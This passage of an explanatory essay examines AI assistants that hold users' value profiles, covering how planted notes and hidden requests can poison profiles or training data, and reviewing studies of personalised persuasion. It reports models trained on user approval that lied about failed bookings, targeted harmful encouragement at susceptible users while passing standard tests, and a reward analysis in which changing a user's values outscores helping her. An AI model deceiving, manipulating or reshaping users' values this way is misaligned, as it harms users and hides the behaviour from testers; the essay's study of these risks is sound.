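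Weights are harder for an outsider to reach but not completely safe. If a developer trains an add-on on Nadia's messages and memories, a sentence planted in them can become part of the training data. Deleting the sentence afterwards won't remove its effect on the add-on. A digital fingerprint of the add-on's file can show whether anyone has changed it since training, but not whether anyone tampered with the training itself.

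If users share add-ons, as in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's work, one altered security add-on would affect everyone who uses it. But an auditor would have 19 files to test instead of one for every customer.

An operator could also change how the system applies the profile without altering the assessment or the profile itself. With Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method, the operator could rate security as fully relevant to every question about money. This would have much the same effect as raising Nadia's security score, but inspecting her profile would not reveal it.

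### Which safeguards would help

People can already read and delete some of what products store about them. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists its saved memories, and users can remove them one at a time. ChatGPT's ad settings have a tab for interests it has inferred from a person's reactions to ads, and Search Engine Land reports that people can delete these separately from their other data. There appears to be no published test of how often people find an entry that someone else planted. A company could run one by adding a harmless false sentence to volunteers' profiles and counting how many volunteers notice it within a month.

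A readable page may also leave things out. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison on a detailed summary that ChatGPT had compiled from earlier chats. Paying users could get a good idea of its contents by giving the model a specially worded request, but few people would think to do this. The summary that users can now edit may still be incomplete, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that deletion may cover only some kinds of data.

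Each entry in a profile could include its source, such as a questionnaire, a message from Nadia or a web page. The assistant could then refuse to learn her values from web pages. Microsoft says that its products already distinguish users' instructions from outside content, but gives no figures on how well this works. If Nadia clicks a summary button, the hidden request can reach the assistant as if she had typed it, and a simple record would wrongly list her as the source. The system would have to record whether she wrote the words herself, and ask her before storing anything she didn't write.

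The record should include the questions as well as the answers. In Li's experiment, the AI model that found the recommendations consistent also judged whether the questions covered the main trade-off, and found that none of the 20 slanted questions did. Checking the questions is one of the few safeguards anyone has tested, though only on simulated shoppers and against a crude form of slanting.

**Storage under the owner's control.** Nadia could keep her profile on her own device or with a company she chooses, and let assistants read it with her permission. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, started Solid, a project that stores people's data this way. Krier also wants users to control the profile their agent builds. The storage technology exists, but its use for value profiles is still a proposal. Storing the profile this way would stop an operator from quietly editing the only copy. Nadia's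 assistant could still save a planted note there with her permission, and she still couldn't control what an operator does after reading the profile.

**A duty of loyalty.** Lawyers and trustees must put their clients' interests before their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding people's data should have similar duties, and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty for privacy law. Such a duty could forbid an operator from tilting Nadia's profile towards an insurer, even if she had clicked "accept" on a page that allowed it. The Data Care Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2018, included such a duty, but Congress did not pass it.

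Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that depends on advertising can't be loyal to its users while its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Their objection is strong for an assistant that earns commission on what it recommends, and weaker for one funded only by subscriptions. A duty of loyalty would also be hard to enforce without audits, because a biased recommendation looks like any other. It wouldn't bind the outsider who planted a note, though it might require the operator to guard against planted notes.

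Data protection law is already a safeguard in some places. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see, correct and, in many cases, erase data about them. It has stricter rules for data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that the stricter rules can also apply to information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that made officials publish their partners' names, which could reveal their sexual orientation.

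A full value profile could well be covered, since one of the PVQ's tradition portraits mentions religious customs. It is less clear whether a score for stimulation or achievement reveals a philosophical belief. California's privacy law avoids this problem by counting inferences about a person's preferences and attitudes as personal information.

The right to correct data is hard to apply to values. Nadia can prove that her address is wrong, but a company could argue that +1.10 is an accurate record of its own estimate. Letting her statement override the estimate would solve this in practice. Moving to a competitor is a harder problem, because the GDPR's right to take data elsewhere covers what people have provided, and regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred. She could take her questionnaire answers with her but might have to leave the inferred profile behind.

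The law has influenced how companies describe their advertising. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's European privacy policy relies on the user's consent for personalised ads, which draw on earlier chats. For generic ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, the policy relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent.

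A refusal doesn't always have much effect, however. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that when researchers at the Spanish institute IMDEA rejected cookies on chatbot sites, 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active. Spain's data protection authority has asked for a review at EU level. The researchers could detect this problem by watching what left the browser. But an operator that tilts a profile does so on its own computers, so to detect it a regulator would need the right to inspect the profile, the instructions given to the model and the contracts with sponsors.

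## When a value profile is used to influence its owner

An accurate value profile can be used against its owner, and may work better than an altered one, because it shows which arguments are likely to appeal to her. Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to find a new lock for her back door, and it recommends a $400 alarm system as well. The alarm works, the price is fair and everything the assistant tells her is true. The assistant mentions the risk of burglary first because personal security is her highest value. If her colleague had asked, it would have started with the discount on his home insurance.

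### Manipulation and persuasion

Many things influence Nadia without persuading her of anything, such as rain on a Sunday morning. An adviser tries to help her decide well, whichever option she chooses, while a persuader wants her to choose a particular one. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes persuasion as openly arguing for a position that the other person can judge on its merits. It defines *manipulation* as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from reasoning.

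This definition combines two philosophical accounts of manipulation that can conflict. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden by nature, so people don't realise how someone is influencing their decisions. Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers faulty, such as more fear than the manipulator thinks a danger deserves.

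On the first account, the assistant manipulates Nadia if she doesn't know that it earns a commission on alarms, or that it mentioned burglary first because of her profile. Telling her both would remove the objection. On Noggle's account, how worried the assistant tries to make her matters more. If burglars often break in through back doors on her street, security is a good reason to buy an alarm, and one a friend might well give her. If break-ins are rare there and the assistant dwells on them to frighten her, it manipulates her even if it discloses the commission and gives the true burglary rate.

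Both accounts are hard to apply to an AI system. Disclosure may leave the influence almost as strong as before, as it did in a shopping experiment described below. Noggle's test is difficult to run because an assistant may have no opinion about how frightened Nadia ought to be. An auditor could instead compare the assistant's recommendations with and without the commission. If it recommends the alarm in the same terms either way, it is probably advising her. If it talks about burglary only when there is a commission, the company is using her concern for security to sell alarms. However, this comparison detects only influence that somebody pays for.

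Shen and colleagues consider manipulation more serious when the person is vulnerable, when the other side has much more power, or when the decision is hard to undo. Manipulating Nadia into buying an alarm she can return within 30 days would be less serious than manipulating her into signing a five-year monitoring contract.

Looking for manipulative language is a poor way to measure influence. Shen and colleagues measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o, which pursued a hidden aim in some conversations. Ratings from existing methods for detecting manipulation did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed.

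### The "Annie" experiment

An experiment from September 2026 is close to Nadia's case because the AI used people's values and circumstances to argue for a choice the researchers had picked in advance. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the evidence could support any order. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again.

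The model argued for one of the six possible rankings and presented it as its own judgement. The researchers had assigned this ranking without regard to the participant's opinion. They also varied two kinds of personalisation separately, with 60 people in each of the four combinations:

- **Personal context.** The model received facts such as the participant's age group, job, income and household, along with scores for the four groups of Schwartz values. It had to connect every reply to the person's life, and it expressed values as plain priorities, such as "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".
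- **Matched style.** The model adapted its tone to the participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks with extroverts.

The evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same throughout. The published totals imply these shares of people who changed their ranking:

| | Plain style | Matched style |
|---|---|---|
| No personal context | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Personal context | 55.0% | 63.3% |

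Overall, 59.2% of people changed their ranking with personal context and 35.0% without it, so the odds of a change were 2.76 times higher with it. Many of the changes brought people closer to the AI's ranking. The average movement towards it was 1.48 with personal context and 0.98 without, on a scale where swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2 and the maximum is 4. The difference is equivalent to one more person in four making a single swap in that direction.

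Matching people's style had no detectable effect on how far they moved towards the AI (1.22 with it and 1.25 without). More people changed their ranking when the style was matched (53.3%, compared with 40.8%), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple outcomes. The style experiment was a weaker test, because participants noticed the personal context much more than the matched style.

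Personal context barely affected what people thought of the AI. On a scale from 0 to 7, their trust in its performance averaged 5.41 with personal context and 5.25 without, and their trust in its morals averaged 5.05 and 4.98. Neither difference was significant, and nor were the changes in how correct, intelligent or likeable they found it. But people did feel more influenced, rating the AI's influence on them at 5.20 out of 7 with personal context and 4.46 without, though recognising the influence evidently didn't stop it from working.

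A company that watched only its trust ratings would therefore miss this kind of influence. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring changes in people's decisions directly.

The experiment has important limits because nobody invested real money and each person had only one conversation. The personal context also combined values with income, age and much else, so we can't tell how much the values contributed. On Susser's account, the AI manipulated people by hiding that somebody had assigned its opinion. Whether this counts as manipulation on Noggle's account is less clear, since the facts were accurate and every ranking was defensible.

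### Why studies of personalised persuasion disagree

Much larger experiments have found that personalising adds very little. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

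A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on average. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. Personalising added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than 1 with any of the three methods tested. The models received people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions their demographic and political details, but no value profiles.

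Hackenburg and colleagues also tried *moral reframing*, which means putting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values. It worked significantly worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. The models had no measurements of the listeners' values, so an accurate profile might have helped, but the result is still evidence against assuming that appeals to values are especially powerful.

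Other results are more favourable to personalising. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 2025 debate experiment with 900 people by Francesco Salvi and others. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the debates with a clear winner. Its odds of success were 81.2% higher than those of human debaters without such information.

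*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies. An error in Nadia's profile could therefore make her harder to influence, though she would also get worse advice.

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Comparing GPT-4 with human debaters doesn't separate the benefit of personal information from the other differences between the model and a person. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised AI with unpersonalised AI, which shows more directly what the personal information adds. Even an unpersonalised chatbot answers each person's objections as they come up, so much of the tailoring happens without a profile.

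The subject probably matters too. Nadia's income and her plans for the next ten years are relevant to which shares she should buy, but less relevant to most political questions. Personal context may have been persuasive in the stock experiment partly because it gave people better reasons.

How researchers measure change could explain more of the disagreement. Rahman and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to invest in each company, on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings shifted towards the AI's ranking by 27.6 points with personal context and 27.4 without. On this measure, the stock experiment found no benefit from personalising either, although with 240 people it could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

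A small shift in opinion can change a close ranking. If Nadia rates one company at 61 and another at 60, a shift of two points in favour of the second reverses their order, but the same shift wouldn't if she rated them at 80 and 40. So personalising could have a small average effect on opinions and still decide many close choices. The stock experiment doesn't prove this explanation, and its large effect on rankings could also be partly due to chance, since small studies are more likely to overestimate an effect.

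Even without personalisation, a chatbot can strongly influence what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of the e-books in their study as "sponsored" and had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. When they also warned people beforehand and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% did, which was not significantly lower.

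When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its promotion, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book and very few could identify which books it had promoted, which made it harder for them to complain. The chatbot influenced more people when it promoted books openly, which casts doubt on the idea that disclosure is enough to protect them.

### How a system can change values by accident

In these experiments, somebody told the AI what to promote. A system could also influence its user's values without anyone intending it, if its developer scores it by user satisfaction.

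Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical account of this. Standard methods score an AI system's actions with a single reward function, as if people's values never changed. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's current state of mind, written *θ* (theta), which the AI's actions can alter. If the person scores each step as they feel at the time, the total over *H* steps is

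*R*<sub>*θ*₀</sub>(*a*₀) + *R*<sub>*θ*₁</sub>(*a*₁) + … + *R*<sub>*θ*ₕ₋₁</sub>(*a*ₕ₋₁),

where *a* is the AI's action at each step and *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a*) is the score it gets from a person in state *θ*. (The full version also includes the state of the world.) An AI system can raise this total by serving the person better or by changing *θ* so that the person is easier to please.

Suppose Nadia can be in one of two states. At present she puts family first, but the assistant could persuade her that visiting her father doesn't matter much, and she would become easygoing about it. She would score its weekly actions like this:

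| What the assistant does | Score if she puts family first | Score if she is easygoing |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her arrange a visit | 6 | 3 |
| Persuades her that visits don't matter | 0 | 9 |
| Suggests a film at home | 1 | 9 |

Visits score only 6 because trains are late and her shifts change. If the assistant helps her arrange a visit every week for ten weeks, it scores 60 points. If it spends the first week changing her mind, it scores nothing that week, but then scores 9 points for each of the nine films that follow, 81 in total. The two plans tie after three weeks, and the second is ahead from the fourth week on.

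Even if the developer only wanted satisfied users, training tries out many variations of a system's behaviour and reinforces those that score well, so the influence could start with a casual remark that her father surely understands how busy she is. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man called Bob, who scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes them, he scores each further exposure at +100, so converting him gives a positive total from the third exposure onward.

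The obvious remedy is to choose more carefully whose opinion counts. For Nadia's ten weeks, the totals would be:

| Who gives the scores | Visits every week | Changing her mind, then films |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia as she is each week | 60 | 81 |
| Nadia as she was at the start | 60 | 9 |
| Nadia as she is at the end | 60 | 90 |

**Her final values** give the assistant the most freedom to influence her. Changing her mind would score higher even over a single week (9 points against 6), because the easygoing Nadia would approve of it afterwards.

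Scoring by her initial values protects her in this example, but it would do harm if she had started with values she needed to outgrow. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging them after he might have begun to question them. This is a form of value lock-in. Scoring by initial values can also make people miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. An assistant that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

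**Her idealised values**, the ones she would hold after careful reflection, avoid some of these problems, but somebody has to decide what they are. If the designers assumed that a wiser Nadia would feel less duty towards her father, the assistant would talk her out of visiting him, supposedly for her own good. It could also make her unhappy with the ideal itself, as with the poet.

We can't tell from the scores which kind of change is good. Suppose Nadia had asked for help with checking her locks twenty times a night, rather than with visiting her father, and the assistant had persuaded her that once was enough. The scores could be the same, but most people would call this successful treatment.

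Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring an AI system, and none works well in every case. Under one of them, the AI should act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. This would stop the assistant from talking Nadia out of her visits, since at the start she'd much rather it stayed silent. But it would also rule out much useful help, because a person's past and future selves often disagree.

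Scoring the assistant over a shorter period doesn't fully solve the problem either. If only the first two weeks counted, the assistant would gain nothing by changing Nadia's mind. Short periods can still encourage other bad influences, such as clickbait, which gets users' attention but eventually loses their trust in the system.

### Models trained on users' approval

Carroll and colleagues' examples prove that a scoring rule can reward unwanted influence, but not that a real training method will produce it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also simulated the users in most of the tests.

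The trained models learned several harmful ways to get approval. They told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted them to. In the test most relevant to personalisation, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

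A value profile could give the same kind of clue. If people who rank stimulation highly tend to give reckless advice good ratings, a model trained on those ratings could learn to give such advice only to them. A tester who used an ordinary profile would see nothing wrong. In the experiment, the trained models often scored much the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

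Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harm. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking test, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

These are old, small models, and the researchers designed the simulated users' feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how often current assistants manipulate people. But a similar, much milder problem soon occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that the changes had included an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its pre-release tests had not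 detected the problem.

Later research with real people also suggests that approval is an unreliable guide to the quality of an AI's advice. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Myra Cheng and others in which people trusted and preferred an AI that affirmed their views, even though its advice left them with less constructive intentions. A developer who trained an AI on those people's ratings would reward the worse advice.

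These experiments measured choices, opinions, beliefs or the ratings of simulated users, but not whether a person's values changed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on political opinions remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. But values are more stable than opinions, and *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists how AI changes them as an open question. To answer it, researchers could give people the PVQ before and after a year of using an assistant, and compare them with similar people who didn't use one.

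### Weaponised empathy

Nadia might be especially open to influence from an assistant that seems to understand her. Yun and colleagues warn of *weaponised empathy*, in which an AI system uses the appearance of understanding a person to deceive or misdirect them. This could arise, they write, in assistants that know a user's values but don't serve the user's welfare. For example, Nadia's assistant could tell her that it knows how much she worries about her father, then recommend an expensive monitoring service because the company earns a commission on it.

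Yun and colleagues warn about manipulation, but they did not try to manipulate their 20 participants. They based the warning on how many participants came to believe that AI can understand human values, and on how some accepted mistaken explanations of their own values.

The stock experiment supports only part of the warning. Personal context made the AI more influential, but people didn't like or trust it more, so empathy was probably not the reason. They may have found its arguments more relevant. However, a ten-minute conversation about shares is a poor test of empathy. Someone who has confided in an assistant for two years might well follow its advice because they feel it understands them. Nobody appears to have tested this with value profiles.

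### What the EU ban covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies to a system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if it also seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a harmful way.

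The law can apply even if the company didn't intend the distortion. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques from training, including training on human feedback. The ban could therefore cover the kind of system that Williams and colleagues produced, if it caused significant harm.

The ban probably doesn't cover the sale of Nadia's $400 alarm. The alarm works and she can afford it, so the harm is small even if the assistant hid its commission. According to the Act's recitals, the introductory text that explains its purpose, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are also not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The ban would be much more likely to apply if the assistant used her fear of burglary to sell her a contract that consumed her savings.

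A gradual change in values is harder for the law to deal with. If the assistant talks Nadia out of visiting her father, she may be satisfied and have no financial loss to report. The recitals mention harms that build up over time, but a regulator would still have to identify the harm and show that the assistant caused it.

It would be difficult to prove that a system distorted one person's decision. In the stock experiment, about 59% of people changed their ranking with personal context, but about 35% did so without it. The experiment can show that personal context changed some people's decisions, but not whose. A regulator would probably need the company's records or a randomised test to establish that a system distorts decisions.

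### Recommenders and assistants

A recommender can influence people by choosing what they see, but unlike a chatbot, it can't answer their objections. In the e-book experiment, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book when an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. The figure was 26.8% when a chatbot simply showed sponsored books first, and 61.2% when the chatbot argued for them.

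This comparison covers a single purchase, so it understates how much a feed can influence someone over a longer period. X's ranking moved people's political opinions within weeks, and a company that earns more when its feed's users are angry has a reason to keep them angry. But Nadia's feed has to influence her through other people's posts, and she also gets information from elsewhere. Her assistant can present the case for the alarm, respond to her worry about the cost and place the order in one conversation.

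A general assistant could also gain more than a feed by changing her values, because the same values affect many of its tasks. In the example about her father, the assistant loses 6 points in the first week by changing her mind and gains 3 extra points in each later week, so it breaks even after three weeks. If the same change also made her easier to satisfy about work and money, and the weekly gain rose to 9 points, the assistant would be ahead by the end of the second week. A feed that changed her in the same way would benefit only from how she reacted to posts.

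A general assistant can at least give her ways to resist. It could show her the ordinary argument for buying the alarm beside the one based on her profile, and tell her who earns money if she buys it. Rahman and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, along with controls for removing the personal information behind a recommendation. The results with sponsored labels are a reason not to rely on these measures alone.

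Companies could also remove some of the incentives by keeping value profiles away from any part of an assistant that earns commission, and by not training the assistant on satisfaction ratings given after it could have changed what the user wants. To check for remaining influence, they could withhold the profile in a random share of conversations about purchases and compare what people bought, returned and later regretted. If people with high security scores bought many more alarms when the assistant had access to those scores, the company would still have to find out whether they needed the alarms.
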